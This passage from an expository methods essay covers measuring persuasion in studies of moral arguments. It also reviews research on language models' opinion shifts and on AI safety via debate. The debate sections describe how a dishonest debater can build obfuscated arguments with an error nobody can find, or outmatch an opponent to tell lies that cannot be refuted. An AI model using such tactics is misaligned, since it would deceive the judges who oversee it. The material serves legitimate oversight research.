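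Comparing survival rates between arguments is more misleading. Suppose 40 people would have endorsed the sale anyway, and 90 percent of them still endorse it after reading the uncle's case, compared with 60 percent of those whom an argument persuaded. If the strong case for the sale persuaded 18 people, about 47 of its 58 endorsers would still endorse the sale (81 percent). If a feeble case persuaded only 5, 39 of its 45 endorsers would (87 percent). The feeble case has the higher survival rate only because it persuaded fewer people, and those who were persuaded are more likely to change their minds again.

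This is post-treatment bias, which comes from sorting people by something the experiment has already affected. The safest remedy is to count survivors as a share of everyone assigned to read the cases, which puts the strong case ahead by 47 to 39.

To learn who the survivors are, the researcher can ask everyone for a verdict before they read anything. But Blackwell (2025) warns that asking early may change how people respond to what follows, and analyses designs that ask the question beforehand, afterwards, or at a randomly chosen time. The no-argument group must also answer twice, because some people will change their answers without reading anything.

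### Asking the same person more than once

Asking twice also makes a study more precise, because the researcher can compare each person's final answer with their first. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, reported that asking twice increased precision without distorting the results, and many political scientists adopted the method.

In a much larger test, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six well-known survey experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*). Answering twice cut the standard error by about half. It also shrank the effects by about 20 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5), perhaps because people wanted to appear consistent. Putting more questions between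 the two answers made hardly any difference.

The experiments relevant to the laptop study are those in which different people read different texts. In these, the standard error typically fell by about 41 percent and effects shrank by 21 percent. If the same happened in the laptop study, the 7-point gain would appear as about 5.5 points, but the researcher could detect it with roughly 440 people a group instead of 780. That trade-off is good for testing whether the exchange changed anyone's views, but less good for estimating how much.

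Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their views had changed since the first question. Among those who had given a different answer, half said their view had stayed about the same, and 11 percent said it had moved in the opposite direction. So a researcher should ask Ruth for her verdict again and compare it with her first one, rather than ask her whether the uncle's case changed her mind.

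Asking people for their opinion again after each of two opposing arguments may exaggerate persuasion. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, ran two experiments with about 2,000 Americans each. Some people read one argument and gave their opinion once. Others gave their opinion three times: before reading anything, after reading one argument, and after reading an opposing argument.

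One topic was whether Washington, DC should become a state. An argument about corrupt local officials lowered support by 2.2 points among people who answered once and by 9.2 points among people who answered repeatedly (p = 0.07 for the difference). The other was whether the government should negotiate drug prices. A warning that this could limit access to new medicines lowered support by 23 points among people who answered once and by 51 points among people who answered repeatedly.

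McDonald and Hanmer suggest that people who meet the same question again take it as an invitation to revise their answer, or assume that the researcher now wants their reaction to the new argument. It isn't clear why effects grew here and shrank in the larger test. The number of arguments may matter, since Jordan and colleagues never had people answer after one argument and then again after an opposing one. A study that follows Ruth from one advocate to the next looks more like the statehood experiment, so it might record her as abandoning the sale when she was only acknowledging that the uncle's advocate had a point.

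The earlier check, in which a random half of the participants skip the first question, works here too. If 47 percent endorse the sale when asked once and 41 percent do when asked after each case, the extra questions caused the 6-point gap, apart from sampling error.

### Why everyone shouldn't simply read both

Groups that read only one case might seem unnecessary if people can answer after each case. Everyone could read both cases in random order, and the researcher could compare the average answer given just after the case for the sale with the average given just after the uncle's case.

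Suppose she does this and gets these invented results. After the first case, 58 percent of those who read the sale case endorse the sale, compared with 27 percent of those who read the uncle's, a difference of 31 points. After the second case, the figures are 50 percent of those who have just read the sale case and 44 percent of those who have just read the uncle's, a difference of 6 points. The average of the two differences is 18.5 points, far below the 31-point difference when people have read only one case.

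The trouble is carryover, the influence of the first text on answers given after the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the pooled estimate equals

true effect + ½ × carryover gap

where the carryover gap is the average difference in what the two possible first texts leave behind. Here the gap is 6 − 31 = −25 points, so pooling lowers the estimate by 12.5. Carryover does no harm if both texts leave the same amount behind in the same direction, but two opposing arguments will normally leave people leaning opposite ways.

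Researchers often test for carryover and pool the answers if the result isn't significant. Liu and Zhang advise against this because, under mild conditions, the test is less likely to detect carryover than an ordinary test is to detect an effect of the same size. When they subtracted 0.20 points on a three-point scale from one group's second answers in real survey data, the test still did not detect carryover. They recommend having participants read both texts in studies where there are good grounds to expect equal carryover, such as some comparisons of question wording.

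The answers people give after the first case still form a valid experiment, since at that point they have read only one side. The researcher can pool these answers with those from the single-case groups, and use the final answers to study the balanced exchange.

### Arguments people have already heard

People in the no-argument group have already heard arguments outside the study. Most have been told since childhood to keep their promises, and anyone who has sold a used car has thought about getting a fair price. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, call such earlier influences pretreatment. In one of their studies they controlled what people heard before the main experiment, and in the other they relied on what people had already come across. They argue that an experiment may find no effect because the message had already influenced people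 before the experiment began.

This could reverse the ranking of the two laptop cases if, for example, half the participants already know the uncle's argument and are unaffected by reading it again, while nobody has seen the argument for the sale before.

| Endorsement of the sale | Uncle's case is new | Uncle's case is familiar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 53% | 27% | 40% |
| Case for the uncle | 27% | 27% | 27% |

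In the study, the uncle's case moves people 13 points, compared with 18 for the sale. But it moves people who haven't heard it before 26 points. The uncle's case is the more persuasive argument, and its overall effect is smaller because it had already persuaded many people.

A dilemma with unfamiliar details helps a little. The bridge case is a particularly bad choice because so many people have seen it in classes or online. The researcher can also ask people, after their final verdict, which reasons they had heard before. Their memories will be imperfect, and an argument they have just read may feel familiar. But if most people say they already knew the uncle's reasons and few say they knew the reasons for the sale, she should hesitate to compare the two shifts.

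### A month later

Researchers can question the four groups again after a few weeks. Opinions that AI changed on UK policy had mostly drifted back within months, so an endorsement might survive the counterargument and still fade within weeks without anyone arguing against it further.

The effects of the two cases may also fade at different speeds. Suppose that after a month the shift from the sale case has shrunk from 18 points to 6, because people have forgotten how the argument went, while the shift from the uncle's case has shrunk only from 13 to 10. For people who read both cases, simple addition predicts 45 percent endorsement on the first day, 5 points above the no-argument group, but 36 percent after a month, 4 points below it. Neither day is obviously the right one for judging the exchange, so the researcher should choose the main one in advance and report both.

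Some participants won't return. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* uses real studies to argue that the precision gained by asking people beforehand can outweigh losing many participants. But losing participants can also bias the result. If 320 of the 400 people who read both cases return and 150 of them endorse the sale, the share among those who returned is 47 percent. Among all 400, it could be from 38 percent, if none of the missing people endorse the sale, to 58 percent, if all of them do. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the researcher should check whether people who disliked what they read were less likely to return.

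### The same design with language models as subjects

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used a similar design to study how arguments change language models' positions. They collected about 1,000 human-written arguments on 107 disputed American issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Each model answered neutrally worded questions with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, or with equal numbers for each side, in random order. Five models answered questions about every issue, with 105,930 prompts each, and four more answered questions about the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

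The three-to-one sets work like the deliberately unequal laptop cases. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when it saw only arguments for it, and 93.3 percent of the time when it saw three for and one against. It opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time when it saw only arguments against it, and 59.4 percent of the time when it saw three against and one for. But the side with more arguments did not always have more influence. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, every time it saw only arguments against it, but only 6.7 percent of the time when the set also included one argument in favour. A set with the same number of arguments on each side can therefore persuade much more strongly in one direction.

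Refusals can distort comparisons between trials with and without arguments. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3 percent of trials without arguments, but it stopped refusing once it saw any arguments, even a balanced set. A model might refuse 80 percent of the time and otherwise split evenly, so that 10 percent of its responses favour a policy and 10 percent oppose it. If it always answers after reading arguments against the policy, and 25 percent of its responses are in favour, the arguments seem to have raised support, even though opposition has risen from 10 to 75 percent. Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4 moved against the direction of one-sided arguments on 26 issues, and they attribute the high number to its refusals. "Not sure" answers could cause the same problem in the laptop study, so the researcher should offer that option in every group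 and report it separately.

Triedman and Shmatikov summarise each model's changes in an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100. A change counts only if the model's most common position flips, and it counts three times as much after a balanced set as after a one-sided one. This would be a poor way to analyse the laptop data. The rise from 40 to 47 percent would score zero because most people reject the sale in both groups, while an equally large rise from 47 to 54 percent would count in full.

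Unlike Ruth, a language model can start each trial with no memory of the others, so researchers can test the same model with no arguments, one side and both sides without carryover. But, as with AI judges, running more trials only gives a more precise measurement of that one model. The models' training data also probably included many of the ProCon arguments, so even the answers they gave without being shown arguments may reflect them.

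## Whether argument between equal advocates favours the sounder view

A well-run study can measure how many readers endorse the online sale after hearing both advocates. That number supports the winning side only if there is a merit advantage, meaning that the sounder side wins more often than the other when both argue under equal conditions. If the sounder side won 50 of every 100 such exchanges, the result would be no more informative than a coin toss. If it won 65, the winner would deserve some trust. If it won only 40, perhaps because the readers share a prejudice, people would do better to side with the loser.

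Debate seemed to modestly favour the truth on claims about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft, but moral questions have no established answers to check the results against. The argument that debate favours the sounder moral view therefore rests mostly on theory, and each theory makes assumptions that might not hold for moral questions about laptops and promises.

### Mill's argument for hearing opponents

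The best-known argument comes from the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. Mill argued that a person who can't answer the reasons on the other side, or doesn't know what they are, has no ground for preferring her own opinion, though her reasons may be good and nobody may have refuted them. By this standard, Ruth had no ground for endorsing the sale after reading four sentences in its favour, even if the sale was right.

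Mill thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not only from their own teachers, who present them along with the answers. Such a person knows which objections matter most and has no motive to choose one that is easy to answer. If a doctrine has no living opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. A researcher who asks a model to argue for the uncle does roughly this.

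This argument is about what a person is entitled to believe, and it could be correct even if the worse side won most disputes. Mill conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn, but he expected it to benefit calmer bystanders with no stake in the outcome. Showing that these bystanders will tend to choose the better side after hearing both requires a further argument.

### Advocates who can hide facts but not invent them

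Economists have made such arguments about a simpler situation, in which a decision-maker depends on people who want to influence her. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that these people can withhold facts but cannot lie, because she can verify whatever they disclose.

Suppose four facts bear on the laptop sale and Ruth knows none of them. The points in the table measure how much each fact favours selling online.

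| Fact | Points | Who would disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| The uncle agreed to $200 without knowing the market price | +2 | Advocate for the sale |
| The online buyer will pay today | +1 | Advocate for the sale |
| The uncle stopped looking for a laptop | −3 | Advocate for the uncle |
| The uncle needs a laptop for work next week | −1 | Advocate for the uncle |

The advocate for the sale mentions only the facts worth +2 and +1. If Ruth hears nobody else and takes this at face value, she puts the sale at +3. The uncle's advocate has every reason to disclose the other two facts, and disclosing them brings the total to −1. Ruth would have reached the same answer if she had known all four facts from the start, and she doesn't have to be clever or suspicious to reach it this way.

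A more sophisticated Ruth could have managed with one advocate. If she knew that it mattered whether the uncle had stopped looking, she would notice that the advocate for the sale hadn't mentioned it. An advocate who could have reported that the uncle was still looking would have done so, so she could infer that he had stopped. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sophisticated, knows which facts are relevant and understands what the parties want. When she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough by itself, but it can make up for her ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

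The two laptop advocates disagree about whether the seller may take the online offer, but neither wants Ruth to realise that the seller could phone the uncle and ask to be released, because then both might lose. Competition gives advocates a reason to disclose facts that help one side against the other, but not facts that weaken both cases.

The assumption that advocates cannot lie matters too. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed opponents when the drawbacks of misreporting are prohibitive, but that they are often tolerable. The shared list of facts in the laptop procedure keeps a study close to the first case, provided that neither advocate goes beyond the list.

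### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral expert

People have to find facts before they can disclose them. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts and governments so often rely on partisans when they could hire one impartial investigator. They attributed this to incentives, since it is often impossible to pay investigators for the quality of their information, so their rewards depend on the decision that follows.

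Suppose each side of a dispute has one piece of evidence, which an investigator who looks for it will find half the time. The decision-maker acts only if evidence turns up for exactly one side. If an investigator earns a fee whenever the decision-maker acts, searching one side gives her a 50 percent chance of earning it. Her chance of finding exactly one piece is still 50 percent if she searches both sides, so she gains nothing from the second search. If she instead earns the fee when the decision-maker does nothing, she has no reason to search.

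Two advocates, each paid only for winning, behave differently. The uncle's advocate can't win unless she searches for evidence, and if she does, she has a 25 percent chance of winning even if her rival also searches (a 50 percent chance that she finds her evidence, times a 50 percent chance that the rival doesn't). If the fee is large enough, both search, and the decision-maker gets whatever either of them finds.

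Paid advocates therefore try hard, as Mill's sincere opponents do. A language model isn't paid, although a developer can train it with rewards for winning. If a model has only been told to argue for the uncle, the theory gives little reason to expect it to look hard.

### When rivals keep adding information

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2011; journal version 2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica studied persuaders who choose what to investigate but can't falsify the results. Their standard example, from an earlier paper, is a prosecutor. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor picks a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how the test works.

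If a defence lawyer can order tests too, she orders one that proves a single flagged defendant guilty. The other 59 include 29 guilty and 30 innocent people, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor replies with a test that clears one innocent person, which leaves 29 of each, and the judge convicts all 58. The defence then proves another defendant guilty. Each lawyer always gains by adding one more result, and neither can take back what the other has revealed, so the exchange ends only when the judge knows who is guilty.

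The persuaders in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model choose at the same time, but the logic is similar. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that adding persuaders, or making their aims less alike, cannot reduce the information revealed in the sense they define, and tends to increase it. When two persuaders want exactly opposite things, the decision-maker learns everything under fairly general conditions.

One of these conditions is that each persuader can produce any information a rival could, and more. A defence lawyer who can't afford tests, for example, puts no pressure on the prosecutor. In models where persuaders can investigate less, competition sometimes reduces what people learn. Making the advocates equal helps, but competition can't bring out an argument that neither side can produce, and two copies of one model may both miss the same argument.

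### Is a lie harder to tell than to refute?

The economic models barely cover the long chains of reasoning that AI debate was meant to handle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal for such debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call the claim empirical, so it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an everyday example about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can follow this one line of argument until neither debater has an answer that would change her mind, without comparing every feature of both places. If a skilled opponent couldn't refute the argument at its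 weakest point, she has some reason to trust the rest.

A mathematical example makes the liar's difficulty clearer. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500, and the judge could never count them herself. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. If the debater's two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is false, and the opponent picks a false one. The debater must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

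Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that would take astronomically long to solve directly. They stress that this is an analogy, because people don't check arguments as reliably as a program does.

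In a small experiment, one honest and one lying AI debater took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it identified 88.9 percent if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if the liar could change its answer. The liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake one, so this experiment also assumed verifiable disclosure.

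The judge's rules also affect whether the sounder view wins. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that in the original proposal, a judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. Under this rule, the best strategy is never to lie, if lies are easier to refute than the truth. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) cautions that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute.

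### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Matching advocates in strength is not enough to ensure that the sounder view wins. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests of the proposal with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a long one with a fatal error that neither debater could find.

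Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, and so can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge can check five steps chosen at random, she has a 5 percent chance of finding it. A dishonest debater can also insist that there is a mistake somewhere in a sound 100-step argument, and the judge will find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

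Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller numbers without knowing what those are. A liar denying this picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. A judge might notice that this argument looks odd, but in the physics debates, the dishonest arguments were much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

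A 150-word case for the sale hardly has room for this trick, but moral philosophy has a well-known argument like it. Nearly everyone would agree that the seller may accept a million dollars from a stranger. If he may accept a given sum, one cent less can't make the sale wrong. Repeat that step about a hundred million times, and he may break his promise for $200.01. The uncle's advocate is sure that the conclusion is false, but she can't point to a particular cent that makes the sale wrong. Philosophers call this a sorites argument. People who know the pattern will be suspicious, but they may not recognise it in a subtler chain of moral comparisons.

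Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way for the honest side to win without finding the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, the estimator wins.

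The estimator might give every step of the argument about cents a 99.9999 percent chance of being right. The prover can't show that any one of these figures is unreasonable. But if the doubts are independent, the chance that all hundred million steps are right is practically zero, so the estimator defeats the argument without naming the bad step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using not much more computation than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it can break the claim down stably, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. The proofs also assume that people judge the simplest claims correctly and that the debaters' strategies are close to the best available, though training may not produce such strategies.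 In an earlier version, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

The protocol also rejects some true conclusions, those supported only by delicate arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when an AI model proposes a piece of software, since people can decline to use it. But if a seller rejects the claim that he may take the $300, he is left with the verdict that he may not, which is just as much a moral position. The advocate who plays the prover carries the heavier burden, so a researcher could run the debate twice and swap the roles. If both provers lost, it would be fair to conclude that neither had made a robust case.

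### Facts can be checked, but weights can't

Some of these assumptions hold quite well in ethics. Once the uncle's advocate has made the point about better offers, Ruth can see for herself that it is relevant without having to trust the advocate, just as she wouldn't have to trust someone who showed her a document. Two determined opponents should therefore be good at bringing out the considerations on each side.

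They can't settle how much each consideration counts. In the table, the fact that the uncle had stopped looking was worth −3, and the total was −1. If the advocate for the sale accepts this fact but says it is worth only −1, the total becomes +1 and the sale wins. Ruth can phone the uncle to check whether he stopped looking, but she has no similar way to check the −3. In the economic models, the decision-maker knows what all the facts together would imply, but people in a moral dispute often disagree about exactly that.

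Irving and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. A debate follows one line of argument, but many judgments require combining several. One debater can summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general.

Advocates can test weights by comparing cases. The uncle's advocate might ask Ruth whether a landlord who had promised her a flat could give it to someone who offered 50 percent more. If she thinks the landlord is bound, she has to explain why the seller isn't, or give the promise more weight. The advocate for the sale can reply that losing a home is much worse than losing a cheap laptop. Such comparisons are probably the best reason to expect the sounder view to have an advantage in ethics, because an opponent can attack a verdict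 that fits badly with a person's other judgments.

However, Ruth could restore consistency by deciding that landlords may break their promises too. Someone who gives promises very little weight in every case may be wrong without the comparison revealing any inconsistency. The demand for explicit reasons may also favour the side whose reasons are easier to state. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often have good grounds for confidence that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check. People who have relied on others' promises for decades may likewise know something about their value that they can't spell out, though it is hard to tell such knowledge from habit.

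Some philosophers believe there is no correct weight for a promise. If they are right, "sounder" can only mean closer to what a person would conclude from her own values after careful thought. Argument could still favour the sounder view in that sense, but Ruth and her sister might both be right to draw opposite conclusions from the same exchange.

### When every judge has the same bias

Even when both sides are argued equally well, the judges may be biased. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and asked whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested, among other remedies, a majority vote of several judges, which works well if the judges make different mistakes. For example, if each of 101 independent judges has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is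 right about 98 percent of the time.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people could save each household $200 a year by building an incinerator, but the smoke would drift over a valley where 50 families live. Suppose also that the sounder verdict is that the town may not build it. Two equally able AI advocates argue the question before an audience made up entirely of townspeople.

In the log-odds model used earlier to separate merit, appeal and skill, suppose that the valley's side has a merit gap of +0.4. Without any bias, 60 percent of the judges would side with the valley. But every judge would save money, so let the appeal gap be −1.0. With equally skilled advocates, the log-odds are then −0.6, and only 35 percent side with the valley. A majority of 101 such judges would reach the right verdict about once in a thousand exchanges, far less often than a single judge, because the judges all lean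 the same way.

The townspeople might not notice. Mill observed that people who distrust their own judgment rely on "the world", which for each of them means only the part they meet, such as their party, sect or church. A reader in this town who asks her neighbours will find that most agree with her and all have heard both sides, but none of them is the disinterested bystander Mill described.

One obvious reply is to include people from the valley among the judges. Suppose half the judges now live there and are biased just as strongly the other way. Their log-odds of siding with the valley are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so 80 percent of them do. Across the whole audience, the figure is about 58 percent, so the sounder side wins again. The judges don't need to be unbiased, as long as their biases point in different directions.

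But the result depends on the mix of judges, which someone has to choose. If only one judge in ten comes from the valley, support falls to about 40 percent and the town wins. Choosing judges in proportion to population would include hardly any valley residents. Choosing equal numbers from both places would give 50 families as much weight as a whole town, which many people would call unfair. Neither mix is neutral, because each reflects a view about how to count the interests in dispute.

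Some of those affected by a decision can't help judge the arguments about it. Suppose that the town and the valley settle their dispute by burying the waste at a site that will leak in 200 years. The people who will live there then can have an advocate as good as the one for burial. But everyone judging the arguments benefits from cheap disposal, and nobody who will be harmed by the leak can be recruited as a judge. Animals and people too young to take part are in a similar position.

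But shared biases can weaken. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted opposed letting women vote in national elections. Women could campaign on the question but not vote on it. In 1971 another all-male electorate approved the change by a similar margin. Argument presumably helped, but so did 12 years of generational change and the example of other countries, and a reader in a study gets neither of those.

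A researcher can at least measure some biases without knowing the right verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people's unaided answers are prone to it. For the incinerator, half the readers could get a version in which the smoke drifts from the valley over their own town. If 65 percent permit the incinerator when others breathe the smoke and 20 percent permit it when they breathe it themselves, the 45-point gap comes from who benefits. If hearing equal advocates cut the gap to 15 points, it would have removed much of the bias, whichever verdict is correct. For the buried waste, readers could judge a town that buried its rubbish 200 years ago under what are now their own homes.

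## What a surviving endorsement adds to the evidence

Suppose Ruth has read both advocates and still thinks the seller may take the $300. Her answer is evidence that the sale is right only if people like her are more likely to give it when the sale is right than when it is wrong. This is true of any evidence. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast gives only weak evidence of a fire, even if it has never missed one.

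### Two hundred verdicts

In an invented example, 100 of 200 moral verdicts are sound, and one reader judges each verdict after hearing one argument for it. The readers endorse 70 of the sound verdicts and 60 of the unsound ones, so 70 of the 130 endorsed verdicts, or about 54 percent, are sound. Someone who started at even odds should therefore be about 54 percent confident in a verdict after learning that a reader endorsed it.

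After a balanced exchange, readers endorse 55 of the sound verdicts and 35 of the unsound ones. Now 55 of the 90 endorsed verdicts are sound, or about 61 percent. The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of endorsement if sound ÷ chance of endorsement if unsound)

Statisticians call each of these chances a likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17, after one argument and 0.55/0.35, or about 1.57, after the exchange. Neither ratio is large, so someone who was 90 percent confident in the sale would rise only to 93 percent on learning that Ruth still endorsed it after hearing both sides, and someone who was 10 percent confident would rise to 15 percent.

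Fewer readers endorse a verdict after the exchange, but each endorsement is better evidence. The drop in numbers doesn't cause this improvement. If readers had endorsed 48 sound verdicts and 42 unsound ones, the total would still be 90, but an endorsement would raise confidence only to 53 percent. If the sounder side had no merit advantage, readers would endorse both kinds of verdict equally often, perhaps 45 of each, and a surviving endorsement would leave confidence at 50 percent.

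Most people who endorse a verdict after hearing both sides would also have endorsed it after hearing only one, so Ruth's second answer largely includes her first. Counting the two answers separately and multiplying both ratios, which would give 65 percent, would therefore be a mistake. If we assume that everyone who endorses a verdict after hearing both sides would also have endorsed it after hearing one, readers who hear the case for a verdict and then the reply fall into three groups.

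| Reader's answers | Sound verdicts | Unsound verdicts | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses, and still does after the reply | 55 | 35 | 61% |
| Endorses, then gives the verdict up | 15 | 25 | 38% |
| Never endorses | 30 | 40 | 43% |

An endorsement that does not survive the counterargument is evidence against the verdict. On these figures, it is slightly stronger evidence than if the reader had never agreed. A researcher who reports only the surviving endorsements leaves out this evidence.

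Everything here depends on the 0.55 and the 0.35, which nobody has measured for moral arguments. Philosophers of statistics called likelihoodists would refuse to use such figures because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they compare hypotheses only when the likelihoods are completely objective. Anyone less strict can still use invented figures to see which facts about readers and texts would make survival good evidence.

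### Ten readers of the same two texts

If ten readers independently endorsed the sale after hearing both sides, their ten ratios of 0.55/0.35 would multiply to give odds of about 92 to 1, or a probability of 99 percent. The Condorcet jury theorem generalises the earlier example of 101 independent judges. As such a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches 100 percent.

But the ten readers have all read the same two texts. If the uncle's advocate missed his best reason, all ten judged the sale without it. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to the scene of a crime. The hair could mislead every juror, however many there were. Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that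 the evidence isn't misleading. Discussion doesn't remove this limit, because whatever the jurors say to one another becomes part of the evidence they share.

To apply this to Ruth, suppose that a pair of texts can make a verdict look good or bad. The texts make it look good 70 percent of the time if it is sound and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. When the verdict looks good, 70 percent of readers endorse it, and when it looks bad, 20 percent do. For a single reader, this gives the same likelihoods as before:

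if sound: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55

if unsound: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

The table shows how confident someone who started at even odds should be if every reader endorses the verdict.

| Readers, all endorsing | If their answers are independent | If they all read the same two texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 71% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |

With shared texts, the odds can never exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. After three or four readers have agreed, it is fairly clear that the texts make the sale look good. Asking another thousand would measure the effect of those texts more precisely, but we would learn little more about whether the seller may take the offer. *Jury theorems*, a later chapter on the subject, concludes that in almost all real applications, large groups lack the infallibility once claimed for them.

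Adding pairs of texts can strengthen the evidence even when adding readers to one pair doesn't. If three pairs each make the sale look good, and their flaws are unrelated, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. A researcher with 1,200 readers should therefore give 20 pairs to 60 readers each rather than one pair to all of them. The flaws won't be entirely unrelated, because a model that omits a reason from one pair may omit it from all 20. Readers from one place also share assumptions that adding texts doesn't remove.

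### People who would never have changed their minds

A high survival rate can be a bad sign, because a verdict can survive when readers aren't listening. If 40 of every 100 readers would endorse any verdict whatever they heard, and the other 60 respond as in the first example, then 73 percent endorse sound verdicts after the exchange and 61 percent endorse unsound ones. The average endorsement rate has risen from 45 to 67 percent, but a surviving endorsement now raises the probability that a verdict is sound from 50 percent to only 54 percent, about the same as agreement with a single argument did.

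Hearing both sides could even make people surer of what they already thought. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups reported that their original views had grown stronger. But survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues suggest that people's own reports of how their views changed are a poor guide to actual changes.

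The researcher can reduce the problem by asking for people's views some weeks before they read anything, then looking separately at those who were undecided or opposed. Ruth began on the uncle's side. If she endorses the sale after hearing both advocates, stubbornness can't explain it, though a liking for the more polished text might. An endorsement from someone who favoured the sale all along is weaker evidence that the exchange worked. Their view may still be good, if years of buying and selling have taught them something about such promises, but the researcher could have learned it without running the exchange.

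### An equal hearing for a lopsided question

A newspaper that gives a climate scientist and a climate change denier one paragraph each may leave readers thinking that experts are evenly split. Media critics call this false balance. A balanced exchange about a moral question could similarly suggest to readers that there is much to be said for both sides.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether false balance misleads people who know exactly how expert opinion is split. In three studies, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had chosen these reviews because they were the extremes.

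People who read the two excerpts distinguished good films from mediocre ones slightly less sharply. In the first two studies, the gap between their average scores for good and mediocre films was narrower by about a point or less. In the third, Koehler had participants rate each excerpt to make them pay attention to it, and the gap was 30.5 points, compared with 35.1 among people who saw only the counts.

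Koehler's fourth study, with 393 people, used real answers from a panel of economists. On one statement, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93 percent of the panel agreed and 2 percent disagreed. Participants who also read one comment from each side saw less agreement among the economists than participants who were shown only the percentages. They were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On statements that divided the panel, the comments made little difference.

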